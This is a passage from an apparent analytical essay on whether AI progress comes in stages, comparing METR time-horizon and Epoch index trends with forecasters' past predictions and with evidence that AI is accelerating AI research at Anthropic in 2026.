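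The figures measure output in tokens, which exaggerates the role of agents. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot 50 questions and gets 1,000 tokens in each answer, then gives an agent one job that produces 100,000 tokens. The agent accounts for two thirds of the tokens but only one of 51 requests. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by having several agents work in parallel. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026) notes that such figures don't directly prove gains in productivity or software quality.

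Outside OpenAI, adoption was much lower. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* puts use of agentic tools like Codex at under 1% among ordinary consumers and 17% inside companies. Karpathy guessed in January that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through a change like his own, while the share of the general public aware of it was in the low single digits. December 2025 was a turning point for a group of programmers, but most other people had no comparable experience.

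People who did use Codex gave it bigger jobs as 2026 went on. Among individual users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of the year. This continued growth fits steady improvement better than it fits agents suddenly starting to work in December, in which case requests should have grown quickly and then levelled off. However, users also needed time to learn what they could safely hand over.

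### What the benchmarks could have missed

Karpathy and Willison may still have noticed something that the measurements don't capture, since METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. An agent needs more persistence when a job is messy and has no obvious end, and more judgement when the instructions are incomplete. It could improve a great deal at both and still gain little on tasks designed not to require them.

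METR's measurements are also too imprecise to exclude a moderate jump. The interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, stretches from about five months behind the projected trend to about four months ahead of it. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors warns that many people overstate its precision. The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* goes further, arguing that the test fails to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose interval overlaps substantially with that of GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. If the test can miss a difference that large, the lack of a clear jump in its results for December 2025 is only weak evidence that none occurred.

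AIgazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reports that Epoch AI used models' scores on its broader index to predict their METR horizons. It predicted about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, but METR first measured 4.8 hours. This suggests that Opus 4.5 was better at long software tasks than at other work, and that programmers gained more from it than its index score of 150 indicates.

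But the prediction is well within METR's interval for that measurement, which ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores and found that Claude models had been unusually good at agent tasks for their overall level since mid-2024, so that strength can't explain a sudden change in December.

Some of the testimony also counts against a hidden leap. The faults that Karpathy still saw in January were mostly faults of judgement, such as making unchecked assumptions and failing to ask questions or push back. If any ability jumped, it was more likely persistence than judgement. METR's staff also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by hand, and their impressions broadly matched the "on-trend improvement" in its scores on METR's tasks. But this was only one of the two models that programmers credit with the change, and the staff were evaluating it for dangerous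 abilities, not using it for their daily work.

The threshold explanation is more likely because it requires only improvements that both measures recorded, arriving when many programmers had good reason and some free days to try them. A real jump in persistence, equal to perhaps a few months of ordinary progress, may also have occurred. Researchers could test this by repeating METR's August 2025 review with each major model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, in the same harness, and having maintainers judge which changes they would accept. If the threshold explanation is right, individual faults in the code became rarer at a steady rate while the share of acceptable changes rose sharply. If the faults suddenly became rarer in November, Karpathy was right that this wasn't progress as usual.

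## Whether stages help to predict progress

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that the old pace will continue. Someone who sees a new stage coming might predict that the pace will change, and perhaps which abilities will improve most. Prediction is a harder test of the stages than explaining past scores, because a forecaster has to recognize the new method before seeing its results.

### What forecasters expected in 2024 and 2025

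Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. Much of his forecast extended existing trends. He expected more training compute and better algorithms to have the combined effect of multiplying compute by about ten each year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Chat models could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, and he thought a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan, check their work and correct errors over much longer stretches. He expected AI systems to be more like coworkers than chatbots by 2027.

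Aschenbrenner described the change of method well, but he didn't date it and acknowledged that gains from unhobbling were hard to measure on the same scale as the others. Readers could have learned from him to expect reasoning and agents, but not how many points these would add or how fast scores would rise afterwards. OpenAI's five levels, from the following month, also had the order right, but this wasn't much of a forecast, because the company was already building what it named.

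After reasoning models went on sale, it was still uncertain how fast AI would advance. The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, asked several hundred people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The typical forecast was fairly close on most benchmarks, but AI companies' revenue grew much faster than respondents expected. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

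Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, erred in both directions. At the start of 2025 he thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might plausibly raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two. He then suspected that the year's faster growth might be a one-time bump from o3, and that further reinforcement learning on the same pretrained models would bring smaller gains once developers had made the easy ones. He forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks, the horizon would then reach a 40-hour working week after

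$$170 \times \log_2\frac{2400}{214} \approx 593 \text{ days}$$

or in March 2027. Faisal reported that the best models were already there in November 2026. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the gap of four months is approximate, but progress clearly hadn't slowed as Greenblatt expected.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because the pace might recently have increased. The reported time horizon of a working week matches her 80th percentile, with more than a month of the year left. Her forecast would have been closer if she had fully trusted the faster pace. Later in January, METR published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would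 grow to about 45 hours by the end of December.

### Extending the lines to November 2026

Epoch AI's index allows a cleaner test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174. Epoch AI had fitted its two trend lines to data from 1 September, so neither line used this score. The line for chat models stood at 135.55 on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Extending it by 620 days gives

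$$135.55 + 6.4 \times \frac{620}{365} \approx 146$$

which is 28 points too low. At that pace, the frontier would not reach 174 until early 2031. Leaving out GPT-4, which makes the line steeper, raises the forecast only to 156. The line for reasoning models gives 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points, or five months of progress, above the central forecast.

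This comparison makes stages look more useful than they were at the time, because the second line uses 13 record-setting reasoning models. A forecaster had none of these in the summer of 2024 and only two at the end of that year. The table gives forecasts for 9 November 2026 from straight lines through Epoch AI's scores, using only the records set by various earlier dates. One column ignores stages and uses every record since GPT-4, while the other uses only the records from o1-mini onwards.

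| Latest record used | One line through all records | Line through reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 134 | none available |
| o1, December 2024 | 153 | 186 |
| o3, April 2025 | 161 | 171 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 164 | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 167 | 168 |

In December 2024, a forecaster who knew about the new stage would have had reason to distrust the old line, but would not have known how steep the new one would be. A line drawn through just two reasoning models gave a forecast 12 points too high, while the single line's forecast was 21 points too low. By April 2025, starting a new line gave a much better forecast than the single line, but by August the difference had fallen to four points. By June 2026 it was only one point, because the newer scores then largely determined the slope of both lines.

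So treating reasoning models as a separate stage helped prediction most for roughly a year, when there were enough of them to show the new pace but the older scores still pulled down a single line fitted to all the records. The line for reasoning models stayed accurate after that. Fitted to the six reasoning records up to GPT-5, it predicts 162.1 for the day in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The single line, fitted to records up to the same date, predicts 158.5.

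A forecaster who thought that the agent stage began in November 2025 could have started a third line with Gemini 3 Pro. Fitted to the six records from then until June 2026, that line gives 170 for November, two points more than the line for all reasoning models. This forecast is slightly closer to the actual score, but the difference is small compared with the ten-point width of Epoch AI's interval. Treating agents as a separate stage has so far added little to forecasts on this index.

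These forecasts are reconstructions made after the fact. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results come in, so a forecaster in 2024 would have seen somewhat different numbers. In November 2026, Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. That change is negligible next to an error of 28 points, but it matters for deciding whether Fable 5.2 broke the newer trend, since the top of the interval that day was 173.9.

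### Signs of another speed-up in 2026

Two other recent models were also above the reasoning line. GPT-6 Astra, which held the record before Fable 5.2, scored 169, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2. The frontier rose 11.5 points in the five months after Claude Fable 5, a pace of about 27 points a year. But the next record should exceed the upper edge of a 90% interval about one time in twenty, and several releases have had a chance to do so. Epoch AI calls Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

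The best outside evidence on whether progress has sped up further covers only one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

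The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The 1.4 estimate is more relevant to the industry's frontier, and it is much weaker evidence of a new break.

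The acceleration could also have been partly a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matches the data well.

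If progress jumped at Mythos, the cause affects what to expect next. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that if Anthropic trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute, later models might return to a slower pace. It roughly estimates that the training took $10^{27}$ operations, which is about what the industry's long-run trend would predict but may still have been high for Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had better information and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

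METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's earlier statement that human researchers were responsible for the gains behind Mythos Preview. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was a late version of the one OpenAI had in 2024, which nobody attributed to coding agents, and so doubts the emphasis on AI assistance. The pace could keep rising if AI is now doing much of the research, but there is no reason to expect that if both speed-ups were a one-time benefit of reinforcement learning.

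### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two times. She treats progress as the combined growth of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they have to make up for compute that keeps growing at its old rate. Let $s$ be the overall speed-up and $r$ the old contribution of compute divided by that of algorithms. Progress in algorithms then has to speed up by a factor of

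$$s + (s-1)r$$

With $s = 2$ and equal contributions ($r = 1$), this is 3. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which research output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times K}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is the computing power for experiments. Tripling output with the same computers therefore takes nine times the labour. Her range at this stage is about 4 to 9. She raises it to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

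The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. With $s = 1.3$, the lower figure that METR would not find surprising, and $r = 1$, progress in algorithms has to be only 1.6 times as fast and labour about 2.6 times as productive. The staff's own estimate agrees with the result but supports it only weakly, because the estimate is informal and people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work.

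Few forecasters had expected a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's finding is several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027". That scenario predicted faster progress on benchmarks than occurred in 2025 but, if METR is right, underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. Anthropic's formal threshold for this effect is progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning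 threshold.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress by October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. However, The News International reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

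The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If Cotra is right that ideas become harder to find, growing help from AI could be keeping an index on a straight line. A steady trend would then be poor evidence that AI contributes little. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing models too recent to be included in the October figures.

The next records on Epoch AI's index should help to distinguish between three explanations for Fable 5.2's high score. If the score was mostly chance, the frontier should be about 175 on 9 May 2027, as the reasoning line predicts. If the score was a one-time jump and the old pace has resumed, the frontier should be about 181 on that date. If the pace has doubled to 28 points a year, the frontier should be about 188.
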